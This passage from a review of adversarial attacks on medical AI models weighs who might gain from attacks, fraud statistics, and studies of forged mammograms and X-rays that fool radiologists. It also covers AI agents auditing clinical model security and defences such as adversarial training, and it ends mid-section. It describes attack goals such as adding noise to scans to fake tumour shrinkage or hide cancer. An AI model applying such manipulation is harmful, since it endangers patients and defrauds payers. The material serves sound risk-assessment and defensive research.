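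An insurer would have a reason to attack only if someone else's model determined what the insurer had to pay. The 2018 preprint describes a hypothetical rule that requires insurers to cover eye surgery whenever a particular model confirms diabetic retinopathy. An insurer with access to the photographs before the model processed them might add noise to the mildly positive ones to keep the model from confirming the disease.

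### What the fraud figures count

Official figures measure the money at stake, but not how often anyone has manipulated a model. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an estimate of $56.7 billion in improper Medicare payments for the 2025 fiscal year. Traditional Medicare accounted for $28.8 billion, Medicare Advantage for $23.7 billion and drug coverage for the rest. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that this total is not a measure of fraud. It includes underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to judge. It may also miss some of the cost of aggressive coding, because an extra diagnosis can raise a payment and still meet the rules.

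Enforcement figures are a closer measure of fraud, but they cover only the cases the government pursued. The Department of Justice reported more than $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025 settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against false bills to the government. Healthcare accounted for over $5.7 billion of that.

Prosecutors announce criminal charges for health care fraud together in a yearly "takedown". In 2025 they charged 324 people over schemes with an intended loss of more than $14.6 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Individuals Charged in Northern District of Texas with Health Care Fraud* (2025). The HHS Office of Inspector General's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026) lists 455 defendants and over $6.5 billion. A few very large cases can dominate a year's total, so the smaller sum doesn't mean that fraud halved. Nearly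 a hundred of the defendants each year were doctors or other licensed professionals, so people with a career to lose do face legal risk.

### Drug trials, patients and extortion

A company testing a drug could have the most to gain from a single altered dataset. The 2018 preprint cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval. If a regulator let an algorithm measure tumours before and after treatment, the company could add noise to the later scans so that the tumours seemed to shrink, and could publish the scans without anyone seeing the change. In the 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues add that some researchers might do this to rescue a borderline result for a product they believed would save lives.

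The scenario depends on regulators relying on the algorithm alone. A radiologist who measured the same scans would find no improvement, which would expose the fraud. If a patient has several acceptable scans, the company would be safer submitting the most favourable one than altering any of them.

Patients can change a model's input by describing their symptoms differently. Someone who wants a quicker appointment might exaggerate pain, and someone who wants an opioid might hide a history of addiction. Neither needs to know anything about the model, but this may not get them what they want, since rewording can also lead a model to advise less care.

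A hidden perturbation is a poor tool for extortion because the hospital has to believe the threat. Someone with enough access to alter scans could usually lock the hospital's files instead, which staff would notice at once whether or not the hospital uses AI. Secretly altering a few scans and then revealing it might frighten a hospital into distrusting its whole archive, but forged tumours would do this better than noise that affects only a model. Finlayson thought attacks meant to hurt patients were unlikely. The FAQ compares them to pacemaker hacking, which had been possible for more than a decade, though few people seemed motivated to do it.

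### Whether medicine is unusually exposed

The 2018 preprint argued that medicine might be uniquely susceptible to attack, for both financial and technical reasons. The fraud figures show that the financial premise still holds. But most of this money depends on codes and written records, while the preprint's experiments attacked images. WISeR partly matches the preprint's prediction that insurers would demand algorithmic checks, since software may now help to judge a request. However, Hanson's account of WISeR mentions no image classifier.

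Another premise was that the right answer is often ambiguous, which makes tampering hard to prove. This is still true, but the ambiguity also weakens the motive to tamper, because a doctor can claim a borderline diagnosis without altering anything. Some diagnoses are not ambiguous, and the audit of anaemia after childbirth, for example, could compare each case with clinical criteria.

Finlayson and colleagues also pointed out in their preprint that medical images are highly standardised, so an attack need not survive changes of lighting and angle as it would on a road sign. This helps an attacker who can edit the file, though they thought it might also make defences easier to design. Images still differ between hospitals, and Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost every time. An attack developed on one hospital's images may therefore work less well on another's.

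The premise that most image models share a few architectures has weakened most. In tests by Bortsova and colleagues on retinal images, knowing the target's architecture helped an attacker little if the substitute model lacked the target's pre-training. With language models, an attacker may not need to know the architecture. The plain-English attack got models from three companies to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy.

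Finally, hospitals were slow to update their software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a coding system from 1978, although its successor dated from 1990, and the switch cost some large centres up to $20 million. Newer tools can spread and change faster, as the growth in AI note-writing shows, and Cigna put its new payment rule into effect on a single date. A known weakness may still remain in older systems for years. But slow updates also leave a model exposed to new scanners and diseases, so they are as much a reason to worry about ordinary distribution shift as about attacks.

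Even if every premise were true, showing that medicine is *unusually* exposed would require a comparison with other industries, and the preprint compares it mainly with self-driving cars. Spammers had a direct financial motive and unlimited attempts years earlier, and the 2019 article acknowledges that the problem is not specific to medicine. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that American medical billing gives many people a reason to manipulate whatever determines their payment.

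### Simpler frauds and honest workarounds

A fraudster who wants a melanoma diagnosis could send a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. But according to the 2018 preprint, retinas, X-rays and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could detect this by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or by checking whether someone had already submitted the same picture. Adversarial noise added to the patient's own image would pass both checks because it leaves the identifying features intact.

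This answer holds only if the insurer makes such checks. It also does not cover forgery of the patient's own scan, which Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated a year later. Such forgery leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

Finlayson gave a different reply in the FAQ, arguing that doctors have legal and moral reasons not to send an obvious fake, but that many would feel comfortable rotating an image or picking the best of several. That seems a fair guess, but it makes the computed perturbations of the 2018 experiments less likely to be used, since a doctor who won't submit a false picture may also refuse to add noise to a real one. Finlayson conceded that the imaging attacks were hypothetical and not very realistic in 2019, because no insurers or regulators were known to use image models for approvals. The *Science* article had shifted its focus to billing partly in response to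 such criticism.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, also objects to the treatment of billing. Slee distinguishes an attack, which makes a model err, from a workaround, which changes an input to correct the model's error. Workarounds are routine wherever software makes decisions. For example, after the Canadian province of Ontario automated its welfare decisions, caseworkers learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced the result they thought the law required. Slee argues that attacks and workarounds look identical when nobody knows the right answer for a case, and that calling both of them attacks takes the insurer's side. The *Science* article largely neglects insurers' own conduct. Slee quotes an older paper on the suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse covered care because they know that not everyone will appeal.

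The FAQ appeared five months before Slee's essay but answers part of it. Finlayson wrote that the billing examples were meant to show that people have good and bad motives to shape their data, not to condemn each example as an attack. The article's example of a doctor who tricks an algorithm into approving opioids for a patient in desperate need fits Slee's idea of a workaround. Slee's point about insurers is stronger now because WISeR pays its reviewers from the money Medicare saves by not paying claims.

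An auditor with the patient's chart can often separate a true code from a false one, even if the insurer's model can't, so Slee goes too far in suggesting that the two can't be told apart in practice. The article also proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it. Slee feared this would remove doctors' discretion, but a fingerprint shows only whether the file changed afterwards. Doctors could still choose the angle, the photograph and the billing codes, which are the things they are most likely to change for a patient's sake.

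## How large the clinical risk is

Even if an attack works in a laboratory and somebody could gain from it, the number of patients it would harm depends on how often anyone tries it and whether a doctor corrects the model's mistake. Distribution shift depends on similar things. For $N$ patients, the expected harm from either one is

$$H = N \times a \times s \times m \times h$$

Here $a$ is the share of patients whom the attack or shift reaches, and $s$ is the share of those patients whose result becomes wrong because of it. $m$ is the share of these errors that nobody corrects in time, and $h$ is the average harm from an uncorrected error.

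A 100% success rate in a laboratory measures only $s$, the share of attacks that succeed. An attack that always works but reaches one patient in 10,000 produces as many wrong results as a shift that reaches every patient and makes one result in 10,000 wrong.

| Factor | Ordinary shift | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, patients reached | Often everyone at a hospital, but there is no central count | Unknown, apart from partial evidence on billing |
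| $s$, results that become wrong | Many measurements, mostly of partial losses | Many measurements, from almost none to 100% |
| $m$, errors nobody corrects | Little evidence | Indirect evidence, from tests of whether doctors recognise fake images |
| $h$, harm per uncorrected error | Little evidence | Not measured in the laboratory studies |

Each factor depends on the ones before it, so multiplying figures from unrelated studies can give a misleading estimate. For example, the share of forged tumours that radiologists accept as real is weak evidence of how they would handle faint noise.

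Distribution shift can change a large share of results. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for finding abnormal chest X-rays. At one fixed threshold, its specificity ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets, which means between 0 and 434 false alarms per 1,000 healthy people.

Whether wrong results harm patients is harder to establish. Kelly and colleagues cite a randomised trial of software that interpreted recordings of the baby's heartbeat during labour. The trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies, which they take as a warning that greater accuracy does not necessarily help patients. By the same reasoning, a loss of accuracy does not necessarily harm them, particularly if staff made little use of the software.

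### The record of attacks and withdrawals

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack on a model in medical use. Later that year Kelly and colleagues at Google Health and DeepMind called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present". More recent warnings also rely mostly on research and hypothetical cases. In *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zbrzezny and Grzybowski use laboratory experiments and hypothetical cases to warn of fraud and wrong diagnoses in eye care. In one case, taken from Finlayson and colleagues, an ophthalmologist puts a computed pattern on the camera lens so that another company's software labels every eye as diseased. Abtahi and colleagues based their 2026 analysis of data poisoning on 41 published studies and scenarios of their own.

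The lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack on one patient would look like an ordinary mistake, and ordinary mistakes are poorly recorded. ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, points out that healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of adverse events involving medical devices, called MAUDE. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that MAUDE needs to cover problems specific to AI, including some that would not count as adverse events for an ordinary device.

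In a recent ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI's summary gives no causes for these errors. Respondents had encountered AI scribes most often, and these can simply transcribe a conversation incorrectly. The survey is therefore evidence that AI errors reach patients, but it doesn't show how many of them came from distribution shift or whether anyone caused some of them on purpose.

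Ordinary shift led the University of Michigan's hospital to withdraw the Epic sepsis model, but the later study of the model's alerts did not measure harm to patients. Much of the other evidence comes from running models on old records, where a wrong prediction cannot hurt anyone. So there is good evidence that shift is common and lowers accuracy, but much less about how many people it has injured.

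Better data may be coming. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that the organisation had a contract to help the FDA develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI had also begun to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network for device faults. These reports will not give a rate of problems unless hospitals also record how often they use each tool.

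### How specialists rank the risk

In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Samuel Finlayson asked whether attacks were the biggest concern in medical machine learning and answered, "Nowhere close!" Finlayson first thought of dataset shift, models that learn from confounders or hospital routines rather than the disease, discriminatory bias, overdiagnosis and job losses. Finlayson suggested asking, for each system, whether the people who supply its data want something different from the people who run it, and thought that in many settings they might not.

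Finlayson thought the *Science* article was worth writing even if the risk was fairly small, because senior people at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning and generally did not know that adversarial examples existed.

Kelly and colleagues ranked the risks similarly. They particularly stressed shift for models that use electronic records, because patients and working practices keep changing and a new model can itself change how staff work. Their summary of the main dangers omits attacks, which the article covers in one short paragraph. But the summary lists shift, confounders, bias and new populations in almost the same words as Finlayson's FAQ from seven months earlier, so their judgement may not be fully independent.

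Zbrzezny and Grzybowski sound more alarmed, writing that attacks "can have catastrophic effects in the healthcare industry". They argue that image models are easy to fool, which concerns $s$, and that healthcare involves a lot of money, which concerns motive. Someone could accept both points and still agree with Finlayson that attacks are a minor concern, because neither establishes how often anyone carries one out.

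ECRI publishes a yearly list of the ten most important health technology hazards. According to its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026 Executive Brief*, staff and outside advisers weigh factors such as severity, frequency and how many facilities a hazard could affect, and also look at problem reports. AI has risen quickly on this list. Healthcare Dive (2026) reports that poor governance of AI in medical technology came fifth in 2024 and that the risks of AI came first in 2025. In 2026 the top hazard was the misuse of chatbots.

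ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains chatbots' top ranking mostly by the risks of ordinary use. Chatbots sound confident when they are wrong, nobody has validated them for healthcare, and more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI's analysis. None of the ten hazards is the deliberate manipulation of a model. The closest is the cybersecurity of old medical devices, which ranks eighth. A sudden loss of access to electronic systems, which ransomware can cause, ranks second.

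ECRI's list reflects the judgement of people who see many incident reports, and it favours hazards that someone has noticed. ECRI acknowledges a version of this problem in its separate 2026 list of patient safety concerns, where the fifth item, according to Advisory Board, is a failure to recognise and report harm. The use of AI in diagnosis came first on that list, according to ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*. Although the rankings are a good guide to hospitals' current problems, they are a poor guide to rare attacks designed to go unnoticed.

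### Whether doctors catch the error

A doctor who reads the image independently can overrule a model misled by faint noise, but a forged tumour misleads the doctor too, unless they recognise it as fake.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested forgeries of this kind on mammograms from 1,284 women in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They trained one network to add signs of cancer and another to remove them, and ran the altered images through a breast cancer classifier with an AUROC of 0.82. Of the 363 images the classifier had originally classified correctly, it misclassified 251 (69%) after the changes. It was fooled much more often when signs of cancer were removed (42 of 44 images) than when they were added (209 of 319).

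Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and judged whether each was real. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images as training and judged a new set of 440. The table shows the share of each kind that they recognised:

| Years of experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
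|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues thought that the training showed promise, but it clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years became more suspicious of every image, and so caught more fakes but also rejected half of the real mammograms. The most junior radiologist got worse at spotting fakes. Experience did not seem to help much, since the best results came from someone with seven years.

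The radiologists did not have to give a diagnosis, so the study does not measure $m$ directly. Later work suggests that doctors who accept a fake usually also accept the disease it shows. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries. Half of the 264 X-rays were entirely artificial. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that these radiologists diagnosed both real and fake images with about 92% accuracy. For a fake, an accurate diagnosis means seeing the condition the image was made to show.

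The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of images, some made by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% (apparently seven of the 17) said that some images were artificial. Once they knew that some were fake, they told real from fake 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The 41% figure is closer to normal working conditions, where nobody has warned the radiologist to expect a fake.

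These images did not show real patients, so they are a poor match for an attack on somebody's existing scan. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a closer match in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They gave two newer image generators a healthy person's X-ray and a description of a disease from a real radiology report, and asked for an X-ray that showed the disease. Four radiologists recognised 34.0% of the results as fake, compared with 56.1% of the images that the same generators had made from text alone. The radiologists also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake.

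That last figure matters because real images would far outnumber fakes in a hospital. If 100 out of 100,000 X-rays were the harder kind of forgery, radiologists with these error rates would catch 34 of them and wrongly suspect about 7,600 real ones. Fewer than one in 200 of their suspicions would be right. A hospital could not investigate every suspicion, and its staff would probably soon stop reporting them.

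These tests were harder than clinical work in one respect. Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists normally have a patient's notes and earlier images, which can reveal that a new image belongs to somebody else. These records help less when a forger changes only part of the patient's own scan, though an earlier image could still show that a large tumour had appeared or vanished implausibly fast.

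Errors caused by faint noise should be much easier for doctors to overrule, but only if they don't rely too much on the software, as some radiologists apparently did with older mammography programs. In November, Schabacker also used the example of X-rays to question how much protection a nominal human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each image without knowing how often those clinicians catch a serious error.

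Over-reliance raises $m$ for both shift and attacks, and probably raises it more for missed diseases than for false alarms. An alert gives somebody a reason to check the patient, and nurses at Michigan noticed that there were too many alerts. When a model wrongly calls a patient healthy, often nothing prompts anyone to look again. If a screening programme lets software clear images by itself, no doctor sees those images, and $m$ is close to 1 until the patient develops symptoms or returns for another test.

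### An illustrative comparison

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 screens 100,000 people, of whom 2% have a disease. It catches 1,800 of the 2,000 people with the disease and misses 200. A new scanner then causes a distribution shift that lowers the sensitivity to 0.80, so the model misses 400 people, 200 more than before.

To match this without any shift, an attacker would have to turn 200 correct positives into negatives. That is 10% of everyone with the disease, or one in nine of those the model would have caught. How many images the attacker must alter depends on what the attacker knows. The next table assumes that the attack always works and that the model also flags 10% of the 98,000 healthy people:

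| What the attacker can see | Images to alter for 200 extra missed cases |
|---|---|
| Which patients have the disease and would test positive | 200 |
| Only which images the model flags | About 1,290 |
| Neither | About 11,100 |

A black-box attack that works half the time would need twice as many. If attackers reached only one in 1,000 of the patients with the disease, they would add at most two missed cases, a hundredth of the number the new scanner adds.

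Unlike attacks that alter images one by one, tampering with the model itself can affect every patient, as a new scanner does. An attacker could do this by poisoning the training data or corrupting a software update. The harm could then equal or exceed that from distribution shift. Such an attack also requires more access than any other kind, and nobody knows how likely it is.

The comparison is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular person. After the shift, the model has a 20% chance of missing the disease in a patient who has it, up from 10%. A reliable attack on a chosen patient raises that chance to 100%. But one extra missed case lowers the model's overall sensitivity only from 0.9000 to 0.8995, too small a change for a hospital to notice. A public figure with enemies, or a patient whose illness would cost somebody a lot of money, could therefore face a serious risk from a model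 that looks safe on average.

Fraud may not change the number of missed cases. Suppose a group of clinics manipulates the model into classifying 500 healthy people as diseased, so that an insurer pays for procedures they don't need. The sensitivity stays at 0.90, and the specificity falls from 0.900 to about 0.895. At an invented price of $2,000 per procedure, the insurer loses $1 million, and 500 people undergo unnecessary treatment. Ordinary shift could easily hide these 500 extra false alarms. At the lowest specificity that Kelly and colleagues mention, the model would produce about 42,500 false alarms among the same 98,000 healthy people.

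Counting missed diseases makes even less sense for billing models, because a false code may cost an insurer money without changing anyone's care. A hospital and an insurer can therefore reasonably disagree, given the same evidence, about whether adversarial attacks or distribution shift deserves more attention.

### Whether AI agents lower the skill needed

The frequency of attacks, $a$, could rise if attacks become easier to carry out. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could audit the security of a clinical model without help. Each agent received a trained model, a patient dataset and written instructions, and had up to 40 turns to write and run the code and submit a report. The task had six versions, covering three types of model for each of two problems, diagnosing breast cancer and predicting in-hospital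 death among intensive care patients.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs, while GPT-4o completed 11. GPT-4o stopped before writing the report in five of its failed runs, submitted an empty file in another, and got the four parts right but combined them wrongly in the last. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude, $8 with GPT-4.1 and $27 with GPT-4o. Claude took about 25 minutes to go through all six versions.

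The agents had to calculate a security score that Eniolade had devised in a companion paper and that nobody else has yet validated. It combines four measurements:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (0.35\,s_1 + 0.25\,s_2 + 0.20\,s_3 + 0.20\,s_4)$$

Here $s_1$ is resistance to a one-step gradient attack, $s_2$ is resistance to attempts to infer whose records were in the training data, $s_3$ is calibration, and $s_4$ reflects how many steps it takes to move a patient's data across the decision boundary. Only $s_1$ and $s_4$, which together have 55% of the weight, concern changing the model's answer. The $s_2$ term concerns privacy, and calibration is an ordinary quality measure, although Eniolade calls all four attacks.

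The first measurement, 1 minus the loss of AUROC under attack, also has problems. Eniolade writes that a model falling from a perfect score to chance would get nearly 0, but the formula gives 0.5. Two of the models got a perfect 1.0, and Eniolade acknowledges that they may not have been robust. The attack took its gradients from a simpler substitute model and may never have found a harmful direction. An agent that reproduces the expected score has therefore followed the instructions correctly, but it has not shown that a model is safe.

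The test is narrower evidence about attackers than its success rate suggests. The instructions included pseudocode for every method, so the agents did not have to choose or invent an attack. The models were small and used tables of numbers, not images. The agents also did not have to break into a hospital network or hide what they did. Still, turning a description of an attack into working code used to take some training, and two of the three agents did it every time. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, and stronger agents were available by the end of 2026.

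Forging images has also become easier. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own networks to forge three-dimensional scans. Wang and colleagues have since used general-purpose image generators, though only to produce flat X-rays.

Most people with a motive already had easier methods that needed no programming, so lack of skill was not what stopped them. An outsider who can write code with an agent's help still has to get the altered file into the hospital's archive. Agents probably make the most difference to an insider who can already reach a model and its data but knows little about machine learning. Eniolade gave the agents that same access.

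## Defences built into the model, and whether they help with ordinary shift

Developers usually protect an image classifier against small deliberate changes to its inputs by adding such changes to its training images. This can make the classifier much harder to attack but tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered images. This loss of accuracy would be easier to accept if the same training also prepared a model for a new scanner or hospital. Tests on artificially blurred or noisy images suggest that it can, but most tests on images from other hospitals show no gain.

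### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, a developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget, instead of the loss on the original images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current model to find harmful changes $\delta$, then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs a new search, because changes that fooled the earlier model may not fool the updated one. With ten rounds of PGD per batch, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

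Developers often train on a mixture of altered and unaltered images to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy. TRADES, a widely used method, makes the balance explicit. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced it, divides a model's errors under attack into two groups. Some are images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The rest are images that it gets right, but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change pushes them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each group:

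$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ is low when the model gives the correct diagnosis a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities move when PGD adds its change $\delta^*$. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so it is low whenever the probabilities stay steady, even if the diagnosis is wrong. The developer chooses $\beta$, the weight on the KL term.

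Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and there are two possible diagnoses. One model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% on the original image but only 20% on the altered one. Its loss is about 5.8, nearly all of it from the KL term. Another model gives 70% and 60%, for a loss of about 0.46. TRADES therefore favours the second model, although it gives the correct diagnosis a lower probability on the original image. If $\beta$ were zero, the first model would have the lower loss, 0.11 against 0.36.

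### What non-robust features contribute

Adversarial training costs accuracy partly because it discourages a model from using non-robust features, the predictive patterns that a very small change can reverse. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, measured how much medical classifiers gain from these features. They used five collections from MedMNIST, a public set of small medical images, and a method that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had applied to everyday photographs:

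1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Take each training image that the classifier gets right, choose a class at random, and use 100 rounds of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the classifier choose that class.
3. Relabel the altered image with the randomly chosen class.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on untouched images with their correct labels.

To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. Because the researchers chose the labels at random, the visible signs of disease no longer predict them; only the faint patterns that PGD added do. If the new classifier beats guessing on untouched images, those patterns must also occur naturally and carry information about the disease.

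It did beat guessing on all five collections. On PathMNIST, which contains nine types of tissue from colon slides, its accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it was 81.62%, compared with 50%. (These figures are balanced accuracies, which give each class equal weight.)

Mouton and colleagues then used TRADES to train classifiers that relied mainly on robust features. They tested them on unaltered images, on images that software had corrupted with noise, blur, contrast changes or compression, and against AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. These are the results for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans:

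| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| PathMNIST, attacked | 0% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, unaltered | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| OctMNIST, attacked | 0% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training helped with the corruptions, but on PathMNIST the adversarially trained classifier still got more than half of the corrupted images wrong, and did worse on them than on the attacked ones. Blur or a change of contrast can alter a pixel by much more than the attack budget of 4/255.

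Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of images are corrupted. On PathMNIST, adversarial training loses 12.5 points on unaltered images and gains 20.9 on corrupted ones, so it improves overall performance only if more than about 37% of images are corrupted. For OctMNIST, the threshold is about 24%. A clinic with mostly clean images and no reason to fear an attack would do better with ordinary training.

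The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where adversarial training did not give the best accuracy on corrupted images and the classifier that had learned only from non-robust features did well on them. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore survive blurring or compression. The definition of a non-robust feature concerns only changes that an attacker chooses, so a model that uses such features will not necessarily fail at another hospital.

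The experiment was also far from clinical conditions. The images were 32 pixels wide, the networks had no pre-training, and every corruption was artificial. The researchers acknowledge that adding similar corruptions to ordinary training might have narrowed the gap.

### Tests on images from other hospitals

Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, allows a more realistic test. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to recognise cancer in slides from four of the hospitals and tested them on the fifth. They compared ordinary training with TRADES and with an equal mixture of unaltered and PGD-altered images. The attacks had a budget of 2/255:

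| Test images | Ordinary training | PGD mixture | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, unaltered | 97.5% | 95.3% | 93.6% |
| New hospital, unaltered | 93.6% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Training hospitals, attacked | 0.4% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| New hospital, attacked | 0.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The ordinary network and the PGD-mixture network each lost 3.9 points of accuracy at the new hospital. The TRADES network lost 3.1 points, but it started lower and had the lowest accuracy at the new hospital. Results there varied by about two points between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that adversarial training helped with the change of hospital.

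Changing hospitals also weakened the protection against attacks, by about 22 points for the PGD mixture and 18 for TRADES. A buyer who sees only the developer's attack tests would overestimate how well the model will resist attacks elsewhere.

Other tests on outside patients give similar results. In the kidney-cancer networks of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, adversarial training lowered AUROC on unaltered slides from 0.960 to 0.954 for the ResNet and from 0.958 to 0.938 for the vision transformer.

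In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on 191,027 images from CheXpert and tested them on 22,433 from the NIH. Plain adversarial training did worse than ordinary training. They then gave the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals according to the average and spread of each batch, and used one set for unaltered images and the other for attacked images during training. This brought the network close to the ordinary one on the NIH images, though it remained slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

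The double layers are hard to use in practice because a hospital does not know which images have been attacked, so it cannot tell which set of layers to use. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also found that the double layers gave no extra protection on kidney slides.

In the X-ray study, the defences also produced more useful maps of the pixels that most influenced each answer, a benefit largely separate from accuracy. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). The average for X-rays was 0.57 with ordinary training, 2.20 with adversarial training and 2.69 with the double layers. Even 2.69 is a middling score, but a more readable map might help staff notice that a model is relying on a chest tube or a marker.

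Adversarial training did worse in earlier results on everyday images. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested it on four standard datasets whose test images differ in style or source from the training images, and it lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar images in all four. The largest loss was on photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at new locations, where accuracy fell from 44.1% to 27.5% with the PGD mixture and to 25.3% with TRADES.

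The kind of shift may explain why MedMNIST gave a more favourable result. Noise, blur and compression change an image's fine detail, much as PGD does, whereas another hospital's slides can also differ in their stains and patients. But pre-training could also explain the difference, since only the Camelyon17 networks were pre-trained on everyday photographs.

### The cost in accuracy and the limits of the protection

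The accuracy lost to adversarial training varies widely between tasks. Wiedeman and Wang trained groups of networks to classify electrocardiograms. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings from 83.8% to 83.4% for single-lead recordings with four classes, but from 80.3% to 58.4% for 12-lead recordings with nine classes. Wiedeman and Wang think the networks were too small to learn the more complicated boundary that the larger inputs required.

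More training data can reduce the performance lost to adversarial training. In the study by Han and colleagues, plain adversarial training clearly lowered AUROC on small collections of knee and lung scans, but the drop was smaller on the full CheXpert collection. Pneumonia remained a problem even there, probably because only 2.4% of the images showed it. Adversarial training may therefore reduce performance most for rare diseases.

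The protection also depends on whether the attacker uses the kind of change the developer trained against. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their ResNet against PGD with a budget of 0.0015. At that budget, its AUROC under attack rose from 0.429 to 0.932. On the harder task of classifying stomach cancers, the AUROC under attack rose from zero to 0.595.

At a larger budget of 0.1, still below the level that observers noticed, PGD succeeded on 64% of image tiles against the ordinary ResNet and 72% against the adversarially trained one. The researchers also tried AdvDrop, which removes detail from an image instead of adding a pattern. Depending on its strength, AdvDrop succeeded on 56% to 69% of tiles against the ordinary ResNet and 69% to 76% against the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training gave no protection against AdvDrop and may have made the network slightly easier to fool.

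Wiedeman and Wang tried a different approach, flagging uncertain predictions so that a doctor could review them. They trained several networks to use different features of the heart tracing, partly by giving each network different frequencies, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. Under a strong PGD attack on single-lead recordings, these networks were right only 5.6% of the time, compared with 53% after adversarial training. However, averaged over all possible referral thresholds, 68% of their wrong answers were flagged as uncertain, compared with 16% for an ordinary group of networks.

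This approach did not reduce accuracy on unaltered recordings and added about ten minutes to roughly six hours of training per network. However, it was much less useful for ordinary mistakes. About 20% of its wrong answers on unaltered single-lead recordings counted as uncertain, compared with 14% for the ordinary group. The researchers expect the method to help with distribution shift too, but left that for later work.

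### Choosing which changes to train on

If a model mainly resists the changes in its training, a developer could include likely equipment changes as well as attacks. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried this with a method called robust training with data augmentation (RTDA). Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, here with changes such as higher contrast. RTDA minimises

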